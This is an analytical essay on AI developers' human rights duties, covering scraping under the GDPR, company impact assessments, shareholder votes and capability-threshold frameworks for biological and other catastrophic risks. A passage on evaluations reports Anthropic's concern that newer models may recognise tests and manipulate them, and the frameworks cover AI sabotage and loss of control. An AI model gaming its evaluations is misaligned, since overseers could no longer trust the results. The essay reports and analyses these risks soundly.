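The three-part test comes from a treaty that binds states. The test requires a clear law so that officials cannot interfere with people's lives at will. Companies do not make laws and can generally do whatever the law does not forbid. Applied literally to companies, the requirement would mean that a shop in a country with no privacy law breached human rights by keeping a list of its customers.

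Amnesty points out that the UN committee wants the law to regulate the collection of personal information "whether by public authorities or private individuals or bodies". But the committee is instructing governments to regulate companies, so if the law is missing or vague, the state has failed.

The tests of necessity and proportionality are easier to apply to a company than the test of legitimate aim. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect the same rights as states, and BSR already asks them to use similar tests when two rights conflict. Legitimate aims such as national security and public order, however, are the responsibility of states, while most developers want to sell a product.

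The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has its own test for companies. A company can use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that meets three conditions.

| | Human rights test | Legitimate interest under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A public purpose, such as national security | A lawful, clearly stated and real interest, which may be commercial |
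| Necessity | The least restrictive measure possible | No equally effective and less intrusive way |
| Balance | The benefits outweigh the harm | People's interests and rights do not override the company's interest |

### How regulators treat legitimate interest

The GDPR has no general requirement of consent, which is only one of six possible grounds for using personal data. Amnesty gets this important point wrong when it reports that OpenAI defended its scraping under a "public interest exception to GDPR's requirement of consent".

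In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on scraping by private companies. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) states that consent will probably not work as a legal basis, because a developer cannot identify and ask everyone whose data it scrapes. That leaves legitimate interest as the usual legal basis.

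Providing a chatbot can count as a legitimate interest. If a developer has not yet decided what a general-purpose model will be used for, the EDPB recommends that the developer describe the objective behind the model, such as commercial use or scientific research. The developer can therefore meet the first condition, having a legitimate interest, before settling on a specific use.

To show necessity, a developer may need to scrape a narrower range of sites rather than much of the internet. When regulators balance the developer's interests against people's privacy, they consider what those people could reasonably expect. The man with depression could expect scraping if the forum was open to everyone and warned its users about it, but not if the forum blocked scrapers and told its users that it did not allow AI training. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that the CNIL,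 France's regulator, takes a similar view.

His post is also about his health, which puts it in a category of data that companies generally may not use. Drawing on a 2019 court ruling on search engines, the EDPB suggests some leeway for developers that collect such data by accident. They would still have to filter it out beforehand, delete any they find and stop the model from revealing it.

The EDPB gives two examples of the balancing test. A company that gathers voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, without extra measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text generator can generally rely on it if the company respects copyright, names its sources, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and uses only content that people "have manifestly made" public.

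This last condition excludes information that other people have made public, such as a post by the man's sister about his depression. It also excludes most newspaper stories about private people, and a scrape of the whole web will contain millions of such posts and stories. The example is not a minimum standard, so an ordinary scrape could still be lawful, but a developer could not cite the example to prove it. A developer that uses a dataset scraped by somebody else is still responsible, in principle, for its own use of the data.

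The EDPB therefore holds that scraping without consent may be lawful, depending on the safeguards. It took comments on its draft guidance until 30 October 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, urged the EDPB to go further.

Amnesty also cites actions by national authorities, but they prove less than Amnesty suggests. Italy's regulator formally accused OpenAI in January 2024 of breaking the GDPR, and Poland's opened an investigation, but neither step is a ruling. The Munich court ruling against OpenAI that Amnesty cites was about copyright in song lyrics, not privacy.

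### Whether later safeguards can cure the fault

The EDPB supports Amnesty on one point, accepting that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* had already warned in 2024 that AI companies struggle to comply with people's data rights because of how these models work.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that filtering a model's outputs should not count in the developer's favour. A filter hides personal data but leaves it in the model, so in the firm's view it does not reduce the interference with privacy. The commentary also rejects the comparison with search engines, because a developer cannot remove one person's data from a model the way a search engine can remove a result on request.

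This is a good objection to treating a filter as a complete remedy, but filters are still useful. The man on the forum probably worries less about numbers in a data centre than about his employer finding out that he had depression. A filter that reliably keeps his depression out of the model's outputs protects him from this, at least while the developer controls the model.

Measures taken before training are better. A developer can leave out health forums, strip names and phone numbers, and remove duplicate pages so that the model memorises less. Amnesty is right that the fault is built into an existing model, and these steps come too late to remove it. But developers replace their models often and could use these steps to avoid the fault in later ones.

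### Small models as an alternative

Amnesty argues that developers had an alternative in small language models, which have fewer parameters and often use local or industry-specific data. It describes these models as more accurate and less resource-intensive than large ones. If small models can do the same work, mass scraping is not necessary.

A model's size doesn't determine where its training data comes from. Developers can train small models on scraped text, and they often train them on the outputs of large models, which were themselves trained on scraped text. A small model protects people's privacy only if its developer was careful about the data.

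Small models also cannot do everything that large ones can. One may be enough for a hospital that only wants to summarise discharge letters, but probably not for a company that wants a single product to tutor children, translate contracts and write software. For that company, a small model would probably not be an "equally effective" alternative under the EDPB's test. Amnesty International itself writes that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping", which is close to what a developer would argue to show necessity. Scraping fewer sites and filtering the results is a more convincing alternative.

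### Prohibition or mitigation

BSR treats personal data in a training set mainly as a cause of later leaks, so it recommends standards for the data that developers buy. Amnesty considers the collection itself a breach of the right to privacy and wants it to stop. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, is closer to BSR on this point. The committee accepts that AI can benefit human rights, and calls for regulation that places responsibility on those best able to prevent harm. It complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers.

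Amnesty has some support at the UN for a tougher approach. In 2020 E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN special rapporteur on racism, argued that some digital technologies may need to be banned outright until their risks can be mitigated. Amnesty sets no such condition for lifting its ban, but its definition implies one, since the ban would not cover a new model trained with proper protection for personal data.

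In its conclusion, Amnesty also calls for banning standalone systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination". In one study it cites, 69.7% of the Australian pharmacists that DALL-E drew were men, although 64% of real ones are women. Most general-purpose models probably show some pattern like this, so the ban could cover nearly all of them. Yet Amnesty's advice to companies is milder, asking them to find and eliminate the bias and to withdraw the model only if they cannot.

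Banning a chatbot would also do little for the people whose data its developer has already scraped. Amnesty tells companies to stop scraping personal data without consent, but does not ask them to delete what they have. The man's post would still be on the developer's servers, and the developer could use it in a product that is not "standalone". A more useful rule would require developers to disclose their sources, delete personal data they cannot justify keeping, and show a regulator how they filtered the rest before they train another model. Governments could then ban the models of developers that refused.

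## What developers have done and published

There are four questions to ask about each developer: whether it has a policy that follows the UN Guiding Principles, whether it has assessed the human rights effects of a foundation model or of generative AI more broadly, whether it has published the assessment, and whether the assessment changed a model. The questions are separate because a company can promise to respect human rights without checking whether its model harms anyone, check without publishing the results, or publish them without changing anything.

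| Company | Commitment to the UN Guiding Principles | Assessment | Published | Change to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, in its Global Human Rights Statement | Generative AI, September 2024 to April 2025 | Executive summary | None described in its December 2025 report |
| Google | Yes, restated in June 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Yes, restated in April 2026 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
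| OpenAI | Not established | Planned in a 2024 job advertisement | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | Not researched | Its cloud business's operations and supply chains, 2025 | Not researched | Not researched |
| Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

"Not established" and "not researched" do not mean "no". Microsoft has published a good deal, which makes its record the easiest to follow and has also given critics more material.

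### Microsoft's assessments of AI

Microsoft says in its Global Human Rights Statement that the UN Guiding Principles guide its due diligence. It has also commissioned at least three human rights impact assessments that deal with AI.

Microsoft's earliest human rights assessment of AI dates from 2018. The company's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025*, which its board approved on 2 December 2025, calls that assessment "foundational" to its Responsible AI programme. The programme began a year after the assessment, with a central office and an internal rulebook for product teams. This is the clearest effect that Microsoft claims for any of its assessments. But the company had drafted its AI principles in 2016 and adopted them in 2018, so it was already moving towards such a programme, and it does not identify any rule that came from the assessment. The claimed effect was also on the company's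 procedures rather than on a model.

Microsoft requires staff to send an AI project for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them, or undermine their human rights. This test suits a single product or sale, such as a face recognition tool for a police force. It is less useful for a foundation model, because people could foreseeably misuse almost any such model in one of these ways.

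Microsoft also limits who can use some of its AI services. Customers need approval for facial recognition, for a tool that creates synthetic voices, and for full control over the safety filters on the OpenAI models it hosts. An assessment may have prompted some of these restrictions, but Microsoft does not attribute any of them to one.

Investors brought about the second assessment. Fortune (2021) reported that Microsoft had agreed to an independent review of its contracts with police, immigration enforcement and other government agencies, including their effects on Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Shareholders, including religious orders, then withdrew a proposal they had filed for the annual meeting. Microsoft promised to publish the review in 2022.

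The law firm Foley Hoag, whose human rights practice helped John Ruggie draft the UN Guiding Principles, wrote *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (June 2023). The assessment covers only products licensed to US law enforcement agencies, not a foundation model.

Open MIC, which organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, argued in *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* that the human rights impact assessment fell short of the UN Guiding Principles. Open MIC was one of the groups the assessors had interviewed.

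The third assessment, of generative AI, matters most for foundation models and is the one Microsoft cited in its reply to Amnesty International. Microsoft commissioned it in 2024 and has published an executive summary. In its own report, Microsoft describes the results together with those of a company-wide assessment it commissioned the same year. It says the two "confirmed that our policies are directed at our most salient risks" and helped it find ways to improve its governance, training and consultation.

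That account of what the assessors found is very general. It does not include any harm they found in a model, or any model that Microsoft changed as a result. Microsoft could have given such an example without revealing trade secrets. If the assessors had found that a chatbot gave worse advice about domestic violence in Urdu than in English, for instance, the company could have published the finding, the date of the fix, and the test results before and after.

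### Google's process and OpenAI's job advertisements

Google described its approach at a June 2025 panel hosted by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which companies, campaigners, academics and investors work together on free expression and privacy. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) records the panel.

Alexandria Walden of Google said the company starts with a corporate policy committing it to the UN Guiding Principles. The board reviews human rights risks, and a human rights programme applies the policy across Google's products. The company's AI principles build on those commitments. Under those principles, Google has guidelines on subjects such as privacy and discrimination, and uses tests such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Walden added that this didn't mean Google was doing it perfectly.

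Walden gives a believable account of how a very large company turns a principle into instructions for engineers. But the account only describes a process, and it could be true even if that process had changed no products.

The main evidence of OpenAI's plans is its 2024 job advertisement for a human rights lead. The duties included setting up regular impact assessments of current models and those in development, monitoring harm after release, keeping a database of AI's effects on human rights across the industry, and reporting publicly on OpenAI's performance. Together, these duties would cover most of the due diligence process in the UN Guiding Principles.

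In a later, undated job advertisement, OpenAI sought a human rights and responsible deployment lead for national security. This person would help decide which military and intelligence uses to approve, bring human rights experts into red teaming and help set up monitoring of deployed systems. They would also develop clear criteria to reduce "reliance on ad hoc or case-by-case judgments", which suggests that OpenAI was still making some of these decisions that way. The duties do not include formal impact assessments or public reports on OpenAI's performance.

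The job advertisements are evidence that OpenAI meant to assess its models. They do not prove that it dropped the broader plan for a narrower one, since a company could fill both jobs at once, and they do not show that anyone took either job.

### A change that followed a newspaper report

Journalism prompted the best-documented change at any of these companies. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military was misusing its technology. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank.

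Microsoft hired another law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, the company announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, gives a fuller account.

Microsoft already had most of what the UN Guiding Principles recommend: a policy, regular assessments, outside advisers, and terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The investors who want a report on its due diligence take the case as a sign that the process is ineffective. In their proposal, posted by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, they stress that The Guardian, not Microsoft, found the misuse.

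Microsoft says it could not see what the journalists saw. It does not look at its customers' files, and did not do so even during the investigation. This protects customers' privacy but does not fully explain the failure in May. The second investigation relied on Microsoft's own business data and found evidence of how the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Much of that information was presumably already in the company's records during the first review, when nobody knew what to look for.

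If so, the company needed tips from outside as much as more data. Its own employees had been warning of the same risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing in support of the proposal. Microsoft dismissed four workers who took part in protests in 2025, and the investors argue that this may discourage others from reporting harm.

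The change probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. Microsoft notes that, according to press reports, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, where the surveillance could continue after Microsoft ended its own involvement.

Microsoft also listed five areas for improvement:

- checks before it signs national security contracts
- the handling of security clearances outside the United States
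- regular reviews of its rules on acceptable use
- guidance for employees on applying those rules
- a channel through which employees can raise concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish

The last was already running, and the other four were at various stages. All five concern the company's controls over sales and customers, and none would change a model.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the summary contains no deadlines, does not explain the methods used and leaves out remedy. The complaint about methods is overstated, because Microsoft does explain that the investigators used its business data and not the customer's content. The complaint about remedy is stronger. Microsoft commits in *Respect and promote human rights* to remedy where it "may have caused or contributed to" a harm, but it does not say in the summary whether it contributed to this harm or was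 only directly linked to it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft thinks it owes the people under surveillance anything.

### Reasons for keeping assessments private

Companies have some good reasons not to publish a whole assessment, which may describe a customer's business or a weakness that an attacker could use. Principle 21 of the UN Guiding Principles allows for this, since what a company publishes should not endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

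Legal protection is another likely reason Microsoft published only a summary. The company describes its internal reviews of the Israeli contracts as "attorney-directed". In the United States, work done for legal advice is often protected from disclosure in court, and a company that publishes it can lose that protection. Microsoft does not give this as its reason, but its lawyers very likely considered it.

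At the GNI panel, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India suggested that weak enforcement might produce more meaningful assessments, according to Digital Watch. Companies may be more willing to look for problems if finding one does not bring an automatic penalty. Kakkar was talking about legal enforcement, but assessors may also write less candidly if they expect their work to be published.

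The critics answer that a company must "know and show" that it respects human rights. A private assessment may help the company know this, but it doesn't show it to the people at risk. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025, recommends that companies publish the findings of their due diligence and impact assessments. It repeats the recommendation on a separate page for AI safety staff. Google and Microsoft are founding members of GNI.

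The two sides are closer than they sound. The investors at Microsoft asked for a report "omitting proprietary information", and Principle 21 requires only enough information to judge whether the company's response was adequate. An executive summary could meet that standard if it gave the main findings, the company's response to each, and any recommendations the company rejected. The argument from candour is also weaker once the company has fixed the fault. Security researchers often wait until a software flaw is fixed before describing it publicly, and developers could do the same with the findings of a rights assessment.

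Companies sometimes publish in response to pressure. According to the digital rights group Access Now, Microsoft promised to share a summary of its company-wide review when campaigners wrote to technology companies about a 2025 ranking of the companies' human rights policies. Microsoft later shared the summary.

### Rankings and response rates

Ranking Digital Rights, which produced that ranking, has also written *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, covering consumer services that produce text or still images, such as ChatGPT. The standards call on companies to carry out regular and credible human rights impact assessments, and to commit to changing or ending projects that are likely to harm users or other people. That commitment would connect assessments to decisions, a connection missing from most of the companies' own accounts.

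The standards do not apply to companies merely because they provide foundation models. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model must look into how the provider trained and tested it, and explain how it decided that the provider's information was trustworthy. A model developer that runs its own chatbot must itself disclose how it trained and tested the model.

So far, Ranking Digital Rights has published these only as general statements, without precise indicators or company scores. Any scores would also be limited, because the method counts only what companies disclose about their policies and leaves out journalists' accounts of what the companies did. The Guardian's story about Azure, for example, would not have affected Microsoft's score.

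The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre collects allegations of corporate harm from the press and civil society, invites the accused company to respond, and records whether it does. Its *Accusations and actions* covers more than 700 such invitations to over 300 technology companies between January 2013 and December 2023.

| Group of companies | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|
| All technology companies | 48% |
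| With a human rights policy | 62% |
| With transparency reports | 54% |
| With a business code of conduct | 44% |
| With none of these | 36% |
| Members of the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| Members of GNI | 60% |
| Members of neither | 37% |

The overall response rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. The Centre contacted a growing number of companies over that period, and some of the new ones may have been less used to such letters, but it still considers the fall worrying. Companies replied to only 43% of requests about harm in armed conflicts, although the UN and the OECD expect them to take extra care there.

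Companies with a human rights policy answered much more often than companies with no policy, code or transparency report. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre takes this as a sign that public commitments matter. They may, but big companies are also more likely to have both a policy and staff to answer letters. A reply doesn't establish good conduct either, because a careful investigation and a two-paragraph press office statement each count as one response.

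The data end only 13 months after the release of ChatGPT, and they cover phone makers, social networks and ride-hailing firms as well as AI developers. They help measure how technology companies treat their accusers, but they provide very little information about foundation models.

A smaller, more recent case is less encouraging. In July 2025 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and the World Benchmarking Alliance published a report on more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm linked to 11 companies. They invited all 11 to respond beforehand, but only Foxconn and Samsung did, according to the Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, which all develop foundation models, did not respond. Three of those five have signed up to the UN Guiding Principles, if Google's commitment counts for its parent, Alphabet.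 Microsoft's silence is surprising because it replied so fully about the ranking in the same year.

### Shareholder votes

Investors have had more success than letter-writers in getting assessments done, as the 2021 agreement at Microsoft shows. At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, a shareholder proposal for a report on whether the company's human rights due diligence works won more than 26% of the vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Another, for an impact assessment of data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human rights records, won more than 27%.

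Both proposals lost, but each received a large minority of the votes. The shareholders who filed the due diligence proposal in 2025 held about $80 million of stock in a company worth trillions, so nearly all the votes in favour came from other investors. At Palantir, a data analysis company that works with US immigration authorities, 56% of investors other than insiders backed a human rights impact assessment. Insiders' shares also count in the result, so this figure does not mean the proposal passed.

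The due diligence proposal is on the ballot again for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026, and its backers now hold more than $300 million of stock. The lead filer is an American branch of the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order that was among the investors who won the 2021 agreement. The text posted by IPJC cites reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Microsoft's cloud in its crackdown on immigrants, and notes that employees have filed internal ethics reports about this. Microsoft replied that it does not believe the agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance. The 2021 agreement also covered immigration enforcement, but investors still have concerns about it after the assessment was published.

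In 2021, the investors asked Microsoft only to carry out an assessment. In the new proposal, they ask it to report on how well its due diligence prevents, finds and deals with misuse by customers. This is more useful because it comes much closer to asking whether the process changes anything. Even a majority vote would not compel the company to act, because the proposal is worded as a request to the board.

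Shareholder pressure may become harder to apply. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Microsoft has agreed to keep its shareholders' existing rights through 2027. Investors in other listed developers may first need to secure a similar commitment, and privately held developers have no public shareholder meetings where investors could ask for one.

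## How capability-threshold frameworks work

Capability-threshold frameworks are for harms so large that nobody wants to discover them only after they happen, which is when journalists and shareholders usually press a developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Twelve developers had one by the end of 2025.

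### From a danger to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It starts by describing how the model could lead to a catastrophe: who would want such a weapon, what stops them today, and how the model might help them overcome that obstacle. If would-be attackers mostly fail at the laboratory work, a model that can work out why an experiment failed may help them a great deal, whereas one that can only recite a textbook adds little. The threshold is the level of ability at which the model would remove the obstacle.

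Testers try to find out whether the model has reached the capability threshold. They can set it exam questions, ask specialists to assess its laboratory advice, or compare beginners who use the model with beginners who have only the internet. The developer compares the results with the threshold, ideally leaving a margin for error, because a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

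If the model is well below the threshold, the developer can release it with its ordinary safeguards; otherwise, the developer adds stronger ones. Some of these, such as filters that screen requests and answers, stop users from getting dangerous help. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the filters. A senior executive or a committee then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

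Before setting thresholds, developers choose which domains to cover, and their choices differ. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic (2026) handles in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements. A framework that omits a domain has no threshold for it, and therefore no rule about what to do when a model becomes capable in that domain.

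### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The three best-known frameworks all cover biological weapons. Their current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The table uses Google's September 2025 wording for its threshold.

| | Help for people with limited skills or money | Help for experts and well-funded teams | What follows |
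|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, get significant help to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | A well-funded team no longer needs one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Keep up existing protections, then extend them to more kinds of use |
| OpenAI | Novices get meaningful help to create a known threat | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole process without a human | Safeguards before release at the lower level, and during development too at the higher one |
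| Google | People with low to medium resources get help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate critical level | Mitigation plans that the company has prepared in advance |

In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, according to an update to its announcement of the framework's previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The three companies' thresholds are similar, and each depends on an adjective such as "significant" or "meaningful". Suppose an amateur with an internet connection has a one in 10,000 chance of making a working weapon, and the model raises this to three in 10,000. The chance has tripled, but the increase is 0.02 percentage points. Whether that much help meets the threshold is a judgement, and none of the companies gives a number that would settle it.

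The companies also have to decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because if developers compared each model with those already on sale, every new model would seem to add very little, however dangerous they had all become.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For new weapons, its plan openly promises less than the company believes safety would require. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably take security good enough to resist most state-backed hackers.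 Its own plan is to extend its existing protections, identify the most likely routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the danger meets all five of its criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the UN Guiding Principles, by contrast, a harm can count as severe based on its scale, scope or remediability alone.

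| OpenAI's criterion | What it means | Nearest part of severity under the UN Guiding Principles | A harm it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | None | One that nobody has thought of |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the capability behind the harm | None | Decline in people's critical thinking |
| Severe | The harm reaches the level in OpenAI's definition | Scale and scope combined | The leak of one woman's address |
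| Net new | With the tools of 2021, nobody could do this at the same scale or cost, or the people in question could not do it at all | None | Wrong medical advice |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it | Remediability, in part | Biased hiring |

Three of OpenAI's five criteria have no counterpart in the Guiding Principles because they do not concern the severity of harm. Under the Principles, a company is responsible for harm it causes even if no test could have predicted it or people could already do the same harm in 2021. The "net new" criterion can cover an old harm done far more cheaply, but a model can still add to a familiar harm without OpenAI having to track it.

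A chatbot might misstate the dose of a painkiller and leave 2,000 people with permanent kidney damage. These injuries are grave, and the victims arguably number in the "thousands". The UN's rule would put this harm near the top of the company's list, but OpenAI's criteria exclude it because people could already get a wrong dose from a bad website in 2021. A more basic problem is that the framework tracks dangerous capabilities, while this harm comes from the chatbot's errors, so a test of its medical ability would rate a more error-prone model as safer.

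Slow harms fail instead because they are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Suppose employers use a model that wrongly rejects 2% of job applicants over 50. If ten million of them apply each year, 200,000 lose a job they should have had. If each loses $40,000 in wages, the damage is $8 billion a year and reaches $200 billion after 25 years. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, but the harm would have arrived gradually, and somebody could have corrected the model or compensated the applicants at any point. The same is true of most lost jobs and of the harms that BSR calls cumulative, such as the gradual loss of trust in photographs.

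These exclusions are deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for them. Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn in this way. Those harms need a plan in advance in a way that biased hiring does not, since regulators and courts can detect and correct biased hiring. This argument holds only if someone is actually detecting it, and the framework contains nothing to ensure that.

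### OpenAI drops persuasion

In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories, including persuasion. The criteria immediately led OpenAI to remove persuasion on 15 April 2025.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI as saying that it excluded persuasion risks because the framework is for risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead address them through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring for misuse after release. Risk categories tracked under the framework require tests before release, while monitoring starts once the public has the model.

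Mowshowitz found the reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society as well as developers must respond to persuasion, but pointed to the top threshold that OpenAI had just abolished. A model would have reached that threshold if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model seems clearly capable of causing severe harm, since whoever controlled it could use it on bank staff, soldiers or voters.

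OpenAI is more convincing on ordinary disinformation, which works slowly and which people can rebut, but Mowshowitz is more convincing on the extreme case. One category can cover both, so OpenAI could have dropped the lower thresholds and kept the upper one.

Three developers with much the same evidence have made different choices about persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation*, 2025). That level covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Anthropic includes harmful manipulation in its compliance framework but has no threshold for it in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

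### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall under four headings. *Risk identification* covers finding dangers, including unknown ones. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards, and *risk governance* covers who decides and who checks.

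Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

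The peer ceiling is the most useful number in the study because it reflects what competitors already do. A developer can dismiss a score of 18% by replying that nobody knows how to apply reactor engineers' methods to AI, but that reply doesn't work for a practice that a competitor has adopted. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can make some changes immediately, such as appointing a risk officer, without a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

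The mechanism itself has other weaknesses. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside their predefined categories. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Their plans against losing control of an AI system mostly described research they hoped to do. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

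*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, faults the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In the critic's view, the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

The study has limits, some of which the researchers list. They graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also involved judgement. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and others, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote this study, so companies lost marks for departing from SaferAI's own idea of a good framework. That idea may be right, but a different rubric could rank the companies differently.

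Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times, so its 34% score applies to a text no longer in force. Its new public risk reports and outside reviews would probably earn extra marks, but it would probably lose some for weakening its promise to pause, because the rubric gives credit for committing to pause when safeguards fall short. Google DeepMind published its new version in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and a higher security standard but calls the new governance section thin.

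### Tests that stop telling models apart

A capability threshold is only as useful as the test used to tell whether a model has crossed it. If successive models score 40%, 70%, 95% and 97% on a virology exam, the exam separates the early models well but provides almost no information about the difference between the last two, one of which may be far better at guiding somebody through an experiment.

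An easy test can still show that a weak model is safe, because a model that fails it is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have crossed the threshold or may just be good at tests. When Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards, in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed them, only that it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic acted cautiously, but a developer with the same doubt can instead decide not to apply the safeguards.

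Anthropic (2026) described a related problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Results also depend on how testers run the evaluations. Looking back on its first year under the policy, the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic also acknowledges that newer models may increasingly be able to recognise a test and manipulate it.

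Anthropic has responded by relying less on fixed tests. In 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a general case that a model is far enough from the threshold. Since 2026 it has also stopped listing the exact safeguards each future level requires, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. This avoids having to follow obsolete tests. But these arguments require judgment, so outsiders can't verify them as simply as they can check a test score against a number.

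### The developer as judge

The developer mostly decides whether its own risk assessment is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the risk report omits important information. The Trust can also require an outside review at other times, but the company may keep that review private.

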